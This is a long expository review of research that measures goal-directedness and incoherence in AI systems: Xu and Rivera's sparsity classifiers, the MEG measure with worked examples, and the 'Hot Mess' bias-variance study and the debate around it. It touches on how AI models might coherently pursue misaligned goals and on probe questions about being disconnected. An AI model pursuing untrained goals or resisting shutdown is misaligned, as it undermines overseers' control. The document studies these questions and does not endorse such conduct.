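The number of self-loops was the most useful feature, followed by the number of other states directly reachable from the states a policy visits, and then by how long the policy takes to settle into a repeating loop. Combining features added only 1–4 percentage points of accuracy, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and could directly reach more other states from the ones they visited. Xu and Rivera take this as evidence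 that the score tracks goal-directed behaviour, because earlier theoretical work associated these features with seeking power.

But a classifier can use such features without detecting whether a policy pursues a goal. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, because at least one of the four actions leaves it where it is. A policy that chose at random among only the actions that lead to a different state would have no self-loops and would probably get a high score, despite having no goal.

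Something like this seems to have happened in their next experiment, which used Taxi, a simulated game about picking up and delivering passengers. It has 500 states, too many for the features they had chosen by hand, so they trained neural networks on the policies themselves. These could tell which sampling procedure a new policy came from, but they did poorly on several further tests:

- When Xu and Rivera changed working taxi policies so that they stayed put less often, the networks rated them as more typical of reward-trained policies than the originals.
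- When they altered 70–80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same.
- When they swapped every action with its partner, which exchanges north with south and east with west, the ratings didn't change either.

A taxi that drives in the opposite direction at every turn is no longer pursuing its original goal effectively. Xu and Rivera conclude that the networks may have been measuring how often a policy stays in the same state, and call the Taxi results inconclusive. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, a 2024 forum post from the same project, reports that similar classifiers had matched the researchers' intuitions on tests that included scrambled policies. But there too, the ratings began to fall once the researchers trained a taxi policy for more than about 10,000 rounds, much longer than the policies the classifiers had learned from.

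### Sparse training of a language model

For a language model, Xu and Rivera replaced sparse and dense rewards with sparse and dense training losses. A training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. They further trained copies of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They calculated the loss from every token for the dense version and from one random token per text for the sparse version. They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to distinguish the two versions.

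The classifier had evidently detected a real difference between the models, because it generalised in two tests. In the first, it rated models trained on a different set of maths problems, Orca-Math. It gave the one-token models the highest probability of sparse training and the dense models the lowest, with ten-token models in between. In the second, it was trained on only ten-token and dense models, and it correctly rated one-token models, which it had never seen, as sparser than either.

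It is much less clear that the difference is one of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe Xu and Rivera as claiming that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness. The reasoning is that an agent with few rewards must plan ahead to reach them. If a grid's only reward is in the far corner, the best policy has to cross the whole grid, while frequent small rewards along the way would make many other routes attractive.

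This doesn't carry over to a loss on random tokens. The model still has to predict each token from the correct text before it, with no information about which token will count, so it does best by predicting every token as well as it can. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss on one random token is on average equal to the mean loss on all 100. Sparse training therefore has the same objective as dense training, but a noisier signal. The model also doesn't have to reach a distant outcome, because its predictions don't affect the text that follows.

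A memory-saving method provides some practical evidence that the objective is the same. In *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection*, Simoulin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained models, including LLaMA-2-7B, on random subsets of tokens. They treat this as an approximation to ordinary training and report that it performs on par with ordinary training or with other memory-saving methods.

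(In one place, Xu and Rivera's appendix describes the sparse loss as using the last tokens instead of random ones. That would be a fairer stand-in, since a maths solution usually ends with the answer, but the rest of the paper describes random tokens.)

The classifier may have detected only how much training signal each model received. A ten-token model receives more signal than a one-token model and less than a dense one, so the classifier would rank them in the same order. Xu and Rivera warn that their classifiers may have picked up on quirks of the training process, and that there is no independent way to establish which models are goal-directed.

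Xu and Rivera also tried the classifier on a model trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two responses. The classifier labelled the model as trained on sparse rewards about 66% of the time. Xu and Rivera count this as tentative confirmation, because the method gives one signal per text. But the earlier forum post had predicted that models trained this way would not look much like policies trained on sparse rewards. The result gives the measure little support if the opposite result could also have counted in its favour.

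A simple check is to run the classifier on the original LLaMA-2-7B and on a dense model stopped early in its training. If the classifier labelled both as sparse, it would be detecting how little the models had learned. To test goal-directedness itself, researchers could train two copies of a model to write whole solutions, rewarding the first only for a correct final answer and the second for every correct step. The sparse reward would then depend on what the model had done many steps earlier, as it does for an agent crossing a grid.

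## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts behaviour

MEG, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, is the average amount by which a goal improves our predictions of a system's behaviour, compared with chance, over one run of a task. Watching more runs only makes the estimate more precise, whereas the probability that a system is an agent usually moves towards 0 or 1 the longer we watch.

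To predict behaviour from a goal, we need to know how a system with that goal would act. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that reaches it. This allows for mistakes, whereas if we assumed that the system always chose the best action, a single mistake would refute the goal. The method follows the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957: a model should fit what we know and assume as little as possible beyond that. For example, if we know only that a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, we have no reason to assume that it also prefers turning left.

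The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each average utility that some policy can reach, find the policy that reaches it with the highest entropy, meaning the most random choices.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actions.
4. Subtract the prediction score of a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.

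The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability that a policy gave to the action the system actually took. With natural logarithms, a prediction that gave this action 100% scores 0, one that gave it 50% scores −0.69, and one that gave it 20% scores −1.61. In symbols:

MEG(π, *U*) = max E[Σ (log π′(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))]

Here *U* is the utility function and π is the system's policy. In situation *s*, the policy takes action *a*, one of *n* possible actions. The sum is over the decisions in one run, E is the average over runs, and the maximum is over the policies π′ from step 2.

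### The mouse and the cheese

When there is only one decision, the policies from step 2 give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × *u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility. This is called a Boltzmann policy, and β is its *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, a large β makes the best action nearly certain, and a negative β makes the worst action the most likely.

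In the earlier example, the mouse sees the cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes to it 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 for going to the cheese and −1 for going the other way. A Boltzmann policy goes to the cheese with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β)). For this to equal 0.8, e^β must be four times e^(−β), so e^(2β) = 4 and β = log 2, or about 0.69.

This policy gives a probability of 0.8 to what the mouse does 80% of the time and 0.2 to what it does otherwise. Its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The MEG of the mouse is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

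| Mouse | Gets the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Usually avoids the cheese | 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict its behaviour. As a mouse gets the cheese more often, its score rises slowly at first and then steeply. A mouse that gets the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, nearly twice as much as the 80% mouse.

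The mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that reaches it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, since a mouse choosing at random is equally unlikely to do either. For readers who find this odd, they give a signed variant that multiplies the score by −1 when the system does worse than random choice, so the avoiding mouse scores −0.19. The signed variant seems better for checking whether an agent pursues the goal it was given, and the unsigned one for checking whether it seeks or avoids an outcome at all.

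The Boltzmann form is one way to model mistakes. In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, an agent makes a mistake with a fixed probability, however bad the mistake is, whereas a Boltzmann agent makes worse mistakes less often. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the Boltzmann form from a set of axioms. The core axiom requires that an agent's relative preference between two actions doesn't depend on which other actions are available. Suppose a mouse chooses a slice of cheddar nine times as often as a crumb, and we add a whole Brie, which it likes best. A Boltzmann mouse still chooses the cheddar nine times as often as the crumb, but a mouse with a fixed error rate now chooses them equally often, because both are mistakes.

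### Rescaling, limits and influence

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the MEG. If we count the cheese as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, the best β is half as large and the predictions are the same. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a similar but older method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does, lacks this property when it is given a known utility function. With β fixed at 1, the predictions for a mouse that always gets the cheese would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so the mouse would look more goal-directed only because we changed the scale. For the 80% mouse, doubling would lower the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss.

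MEG is never negative in its unsigned form, and it is 0 for a policy that chooses at random. Its maximum is the sum of log *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If there are several optimal policies, a system that follows one of them scores lower. Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and two are equally good. The most random optimal policy gives each of the two a probability of one half, so the score is log ½ − log ¼ = 0.69, compared with log 4 = 1.39 if only one direction were best. This seems right, since a mouse moving at random would pick one of the two best directions half the time.

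The maximum also grows with the number of decisions. Over ten rounds, the 80% mouse scores 1.9, while a perfect mouse scores only 0.69 in one round. We can therefore compare raw scores only on the same task. Dividing each score by its maximum would help, since the 80% mouse would then score 0.28 over any number of rounds.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no influence over. If the mouse's choice makes no difference to whether it gets cheese, every policy has the same average utility. The most random policy that reaches this utility is the uniform one, so the score is zero. (Rajcic and Søgaard have built counterexamples around cases of this kind.)

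### Means that look like ends

*Pseudo-terminal goals* are means that we can't distinguish from ends by their MEG scores. Suppose that a decision *D* affects an outcome *T* only through some intermediate variables *S*, so that once we know *S*, *D* tells us nothing more about *T*. The system's MEG towards *S* is then provably at least as high as its MEG towards *T*, provided that we allow every possible utility function over each.

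For example, suppose a mouse cares only about surviving the winter, and its chance of survival is 90% with the cheese and 40% without it. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, we can replace this utility function with one over cheese alone, which assigns 0.9 to getting the cheese and 0.4 to missing it. Every policy has the same average utility under both functions, so both give the same predictions. In general, we can translate any utility function over *T* into one over *S* by averaging in this way, so utility functions over *S* can predict the behaviour at least as well as those over *T*.

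The condition on *S* is important. Suppose someone takes an umbrella exactly when it is raining, which is on half of all days.

- Whether they have an umbrella gives a MEG of 0, because a coin-tosser would also have one on half of all days.
- Whether they stay dry gives 0.35. This goal predicts their choice perfectly on rainy days (0.69) and not at all on fine days (0).
- The umbrella and the weather together give 0.69, because "an umbrella when it rains and none when it doesn't" predicts every choice.

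The umbrella and the weather together satisfy the condition, but the umbrella alone doesn't, since staying dry also depends on the weather. As the theorem requires, the score for the two together is at least as high as the score for staying dry.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we don't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness. An agent with a goal for next week must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow. This is useful for safety, because an agent's long-term plans should affect things we can measure soon. But "tomorrow" has to include everything through which today's choices affect next week, and we may not know what all of those things are. The theorem also means that a high score for some outcome doesn't show the agent wants it for its own sake.

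### Computing the score

To find the best β, MacDermott and colleagues use gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a number in the direction that improves the result. The slope of the prediction score is very simple:

slope = average utility of the real system − average utility of the Boltzmann policy

If the real system has higher average utility than the Boltzmann policy, we raise β, and if it has lower average utility, we lower β. For the 80% mouse, whose average utility is 0.6, we can start at β = 0, where the Boltzmann mouse averages 0. The slope is 0.6, so we raise β. If we overshoot to β = 1, the Boltzmann mouse averages 0.76, so we lower β. The two averages are equal at β = 0.69. The curve has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one.

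In a task with many steps, the value of an action also depends on what the agent does later. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards:

*Q*ₜ = E[*U*ₜ + (1/β) log Σ exp(β*Q*ₜ₊₁)]

Here *Q*ₜ is the value of an action at step *t*, *U*ₜ is the utility at that step, and the sum is over all actions at the next step. For positive β, the logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum, which depends mostly on the best actions but gives the others some weight. Using these values in place of *u* gives the Boltzmann policy for the whole task.

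When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. If we suspect only that the mouse cares about the cheese in some way, there are three possibilities: it prefers having cheese, prefers not having it, or is indifferent. In a larger environment, the utility function can be a neural network that assigns a number to every state. The algorithm then adjusts the network together with β, raising the utility of states that the real system visits more often than the Boltzmann policy does. This search can get stuck before it finds the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

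If we have recordings of a system but not its policy, we can average over the recorded runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but it tends to be too high when there are few runs, because we choose β to fit the same runs that we score. For example, a mouse that decides by coin toss and happens to get the cheese seven times in ten would score 0.08 instead of 0.

### Two experiments beside a cliff

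The experiments use CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. It gets +10 for each step it spends in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square further up than its move would have taken it.

In one experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but chose a random action with probability ε. MacDermott and colleagues computed the score for the environment's rewards (known goal) and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find (unknown goal).

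| ε | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the actions become more random, as expected. The large gap between the columns is more surprising, because with one random action in ten, the real goal seems to predict the agent's behaviour far less well than an invented one. A likely reason is that a Boltzmann agent would rarely make a mistake next to a cliff, whereas this agent acts randomly there as often as anywhere else. With the real goal, the method can account for the falls only by using a low β, which predicts frequent mistakes everywhere. A utility function that penalises the cliff less can fit both the falls and the agent's general direction. If so, the known-goal score depends heavily on whether the system's mistakes follow the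 pattern assumed by the Boltzmann form.

In the other experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score roughly halves as the goal gets easier, with a slight rise at the end. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than one that rewards the whole region.

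In the top row, the unknown-goal score averages 34.3 and the known-goal score averages 37.8. The unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score if the network can represent the real rewards, so the algorithm apparently didn't always find the best utility function, even on a grid of 40 squares.

### A clumsy agent doing its best

Everitt and colleagues object that MEG and several other measures fail to separate goal-directedness from capability. For a known goal, the slope formula supports this objection. The formula uses only one fact about the real system, its average utility, and every system scores zero at β = 0, where the Boltzmann policy is the same as chance. Two systems with the same average utility in the same environment therefore get the same MEG, however differently they behave. A mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the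 time when it is on the right, also scores 0.19. Known-goal MEG in effect measures success, on a scale that reflects how hard that success would be to achieve by chance.

Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell and identifies the side with the cheese only 80% of the time, but always runs to the side it identifies. A second mouse always knows where the cheese is but goes there only 80% of the time. Both score 0.19 on MEG. The fraction score divides what each mouse achieved by the most it could have achieved, so the first mouse gets 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 and the second gets 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6.

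MEG handles this case better if we describe the situation differently. The policy gives the probability of each action *given what the system observes*. If we record what the clumsy mouse smells instead of where the cheese is, the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly, and its MEG rises to 0.69. This description treats the mouse's weak nose as part of the environment, so it no longer lowers the mouse's MEG.

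This works for limits on what an agent can perceive, but a language model's limits are often in its reasoning. We can see exactly what text the model receives. Its errors occur between reading that text and choosing an action, and MEG treats this step as part of the decision. So a weak model that reasons as carefully as it can would look less goal-directed than a strong one that hardly tries.

On the other hand, MEG doesn't require an estimate of capability, and it can search for goals that nobody gave the system.

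### Why language models are hard to score

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the simplest way to apply MEG to a language model, measuring how goal-directed it is towards the text it writes, wouldn't be very insightful. If we allow any utility function over texts, we can choose one that assigns each text the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With β = 1, the Boltzmann policy is then identical to the model. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random guessing gives a log-probability of −11.5 per token. A model whose choices have an average entropy of 0.5 would therefore have a MEG of 11.0 per token, whether it was writing poetry or fixing a bug, and a model stuck repeating one word would have the maximum MEG.

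MEG avoids this trivial result by measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the system's own actions. For a coding agent, the variable might be whether the tests pass. Whoever applies the measure has to choose the variable well. If we choose the final contents of the file, we are almost scoring the text itself. If we choose whether the tests pass, but the agent is trying to make the program fast, a strongly goal-directed agent may get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that finding no evidence of goal-directedness with the chosen variables doesn't necessarily mean the agent lacks it.

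The variables must also include the agent's instructions. Suppose we tell an agent to fetch a red block in half of its runs and a blue one in the other half, and it always obeys. If we look only at the colour it fetches, its choices seem random and it scores zero. Including the instruction raises its score to the maximum.

The number of possible actions is a practical obstacle. The algorithm needs a value for every action in every situation, which is easy on a grid, but an agent that writes 200-token commands from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^1000 possible commands. One could group these into a few types, such as "read a file" or "run the tests", but the score depends on how finely we divide them.

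We also need access to the environment, because we can't construct the Boltzmann policies without knowing what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Recordings show only what the system did. We can try other actions in a simulation, but if an agent negotiated with a customer last week, we can't find out what the customer would have replied to a different offer.

Finally, a score applies only to the situations that the system encounters. Two agents might have completely different scores even if they would act identically in every situation except the first, where one enters a building full of things to do and the other enters an empty courtyard, because they then spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment could help to distinguish real goals from ones that merely happened to fit the behaviour. Kenton and colleagues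 had already used such changes in a 2023 method for discovering agents, but it gives only a yes or no answer.

### The nearest experiments on language models

No one seems to have published a MEG score for a language model. Arghal and colleagues discuss MEG in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* but don't compute it. They note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. MEG doesn't assume perfect maximisation, but generalisation to new environments is still a problem for it.

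Two studies from October 2026 use closely related methods. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a utility function and a rationality parameter to the choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played games of at most five rounds, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common project. The games were small enough for the researchers to calculate the value of every option.

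Abels and colleagues also had to deal with the scaling problem. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine both. They fixed the scale of the utility function by making the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to 1, whereas MEG searches over β and ignores its scale. They also point out that the rationality parameter can't be used to tell why choices depart from the best option. Poor evaluation of the options and inconsistent choice both lower it, just as a poor sense of smell and laziness both lower a mouse's MEG.

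A utility function fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others, but the fitted weights differed between games. When the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the average weight on the environment was 0.99 in a game about averting a shared loss and 0.42 in one about using a shared resource. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the shared-resource game. But restraint in that game can benefit the player as well as protect the resource, so the same choices may fit either goal. This ambiguity would affect MEG whenever two goals lead to the same actions.

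The other study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. MacDermott and colleagues had hoped to do something similar by applying MEG to a neural network with utility functions that take its internal activity as input. Okcu, Wang and colleagues, who include several researchers from the earlier grid-world study, fitted a function that gives each state a value based on the model's activity in that state. They assumed that the agent tends to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

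On states not used for fitting, the method predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning. When the researchers forced the model to answer without reasoning, the method predicted 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. The method predicted an optimal planner's choices substantially better, so a poor choice of inputs is unlikely to be the only reason for the model's low figures.

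These percentages aren't MEG scores, because Okcu and colleagues counted correct predictions instead of averaging log probabilities. Their function compares only the next states, without calculating a route, and may predict the model's behaviour less well than the goal in the prompt would. At points throughout the model's reasoning, the move it currently favoured was one of the best moves 76.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with 45.2%, partly because a state can have more than one best move, but it suggests that assuming the agent wants to reach the goal would predict its behaviour quite well.

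Known-goal MEG would be easy to compute in this grid world. It has only 142 states and four moves, and the researchers know exactly what each move does. The model also receives the whole grid at every step and has no memory of earlier steps, as the algorithm assumes. One would only have to choose a utility function, such as −1 for every step before reaching the goal, and compare the model's average utility with those of the Boltzmann policies.

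## Error-incoherence: the share of a model's mistakes that is random

An agent that fails the same way every time may be pursuing something other than its given goal, while one that fails differently each time may not be pursuing anything consistently. In the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein used this contrast to question the common assumption that a very intelligent AI will pursue a goal single-mindedly. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet their goals change and conflict, and they often sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein hypothesized that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

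Sohl-Dickstein tested this with 14 scientists. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five, including one who had also written a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence. Another six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well one fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

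These results are the opinions of 11 people, who agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that clever behaviour may look incoherent to people who don't understand the plan behind it. In the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter suspects that the judges confused coherence with being simple to describe. The commenter's example is an oak tree, which seems coherent but wouldn't pull a lever to get water when it needed it. The same commenter thinks the result for organisations may come from how they were chosen. If organisations become well known by being either clever or well coordinated, a list of well-known ones will leave out those that are neither, and the two qualities will seem opposed even if they are unrelated.

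The essay is also the source of the split mentioned earlier, in which effective capability is total capability times the fraction applied coherently. The survey didn't measure this fraction. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has 50. Less coherent agents can therefore be more effective, as the essay acknowledges. Another commenter in the forum discussion gives the example of amoebas, which may well be more coherent than people, though a person can kill large numbers of them by pouring bleach down a drain.

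### Splitting the error in two

A footnote in the essay restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, two quantities that one can measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into an experiment, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the researchers. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

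The *bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. The *variance* is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its own average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many copies of a model, each trained separately, whereas Hägele and colleagues apply it to repeated attempts by one model. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

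error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a share of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a small model repeatedly estimates the height of a 9 cm block. Its estimates average 10.26 cm, so the squared bias is 1.26², or about 1.6. They typically lie 1.26 cm from that average, so the variance is also about 1.6. A larger model's estimates average 9.4 cm and typically lie 0.8 cm from that average.

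| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Larger | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The larger model is more accurate on average and less erratic. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its squared bias fell more (90%) than its variance (60%). Error-incoherence can therefore rise even as a model's behaviour becomes more consistent.

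For a coding agent, whose program either passes or fails each automatic test, the share is the chance that the agent would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again. If the agent passes a certain test in 70% of its attempts, the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the share is 0.21 ÷ (0.09 + 0.21) = 0.7. This equals the pass rate, as it would for any other pass rate.

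For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so the tasks with the most errors count most. Suppose an agent passes one test 90% of the time and never passes another. The variances are 0.09 and 0, the errors are 0.1 and 1, and the overall share is only 0.08.

Multiple-choice answers have no numerical distance between them, so the researchers treat each answer as a set of probabilities, one for each option. Their main version averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all attempts and measures differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. They also report a version based on squared differences and say the trends are similar, but the shares can differ widely. For example, a model that picks one of four options at random gets a share of 0.5 with squared differences and about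 0.93 with the main version.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in summer 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes faults in real software and automatic tests check the result.
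- Safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

Each model did each task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples. They also let the Anthropic and OpenAI models give a probability for every option, so an unsure model could give the same probabilities each time instead of guessing differently.

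The researchers grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. They report this for every task and model, though their overview of the safety questions leaves out the sets that had no noticeable trend. Some safety questions had no answer options and so no right answer from which to measure bias. For these, the researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured only their spread, which also generally grew with the length of reasoning.

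Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation, since models reason longer about harder questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows how much difficulty can matter. Across 8,000 runs of four models, accuracy was 82–87% on questions where an agent used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where it used four or more. But on the hardest questions, under lenient grading, the relationship reversed for three of the four models. Difficulty doesn't always make errors more random, because an agent can be consistently wrong about a hard question. It could still explain a trend across groups of questions.

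Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at the median length, and the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although average accuracy was similar in the two halves. For example, suppose the short attempts always get one question right and another wrong, while the long attempts get each right half the time. Both halves are 50% accurate, but only the long attempts have random errors.

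This comparison rules out the explanation that the long attempts had harder questions. But another forum critic points out that a short argument may plausibly support fewer answers to a question than a long one can. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. A model's confusion on some attempts could also cause both the longer reasoning and the more varied answers.

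The researchers' experiment with reasoning budgets, settings that control how much a model reasons, fits the second possibility. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors more random, we would expect error-incoherence to increase. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself, but they couldn't confirm this. The frequency of the word "wait" in a model's reasoning, a rough sign of backtracking, had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA.

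Averaging several attempts also reduces the random share of error. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. Averaging four estimates from the larger model in the invented example would reduce its variance from 0.64 to 0.16 and its random share from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

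### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in their study, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy. Squared bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

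Growing ability could produce both trends without any change in how steadily the models pursue a goal. A small model might always give the same wrong answer to a hard question, while a larger one gets it right half the time. The larger model is better, but its errors are now partly random. On an easy question, a small model might slip occasionally and a larger one never. The larger model's remaining errors would then be on the few questions it always gets wrong, perhaps including some where the answer key is wrong, although the calculation assumes the key is correct.

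In the forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the paper emphasises the wrong results. In most of the experiments on model size, error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as size increased. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. RobertM thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise.

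Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence robustly increases with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But those two are the 2023 survey of opinions and an experiment with very small models trained on an artificial task. The third, which gave the mixed result, is the only one that measures the errors of ordinary language models.

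In the artificial task, the researchers trained models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than others. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 recorded paths. The researchers then started each model from 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

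RobertM objects that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability rather than from aiming at a different point, so their errors are little evidence about a capable system with the wrong goal. This seems right, and the fraction score is meant to draw the same distinction between capability and propensity. The variance must reflect differences between starting points rather than randomness between attempts, because these models always chose the most probable next token and would take exactly the same path if started twice from the same point.

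Hägele and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect random errors. Of all the ways a complicated system could behave, very few amount to optimising a fixed goal, and small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. RobertM answers the first point with a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, which says that very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, but developers train language models to do it. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this and says any such property takes hard work. On this view, developers work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. So the theoretical argument doesn't settle whether bias or variance will shrink faster.

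### From "incoherence" to "error-incoherence"

The original paper called its measure "incoherence", which RobertM considers extremely misleading. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. But a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would have a share close to 1 while almost never failing. RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured that such a model won't coherently pursue harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has a share of 0, so it counts as perfectly coherent.

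Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model but thinks a high share is still reassuring, because it suggests that if a model sometimes pursues a goal nobody trained it to pursue, the goal will differ from one run to the next. Another of the researchers conceded that the word had caused a lot of confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other, neither of which the paper studied.

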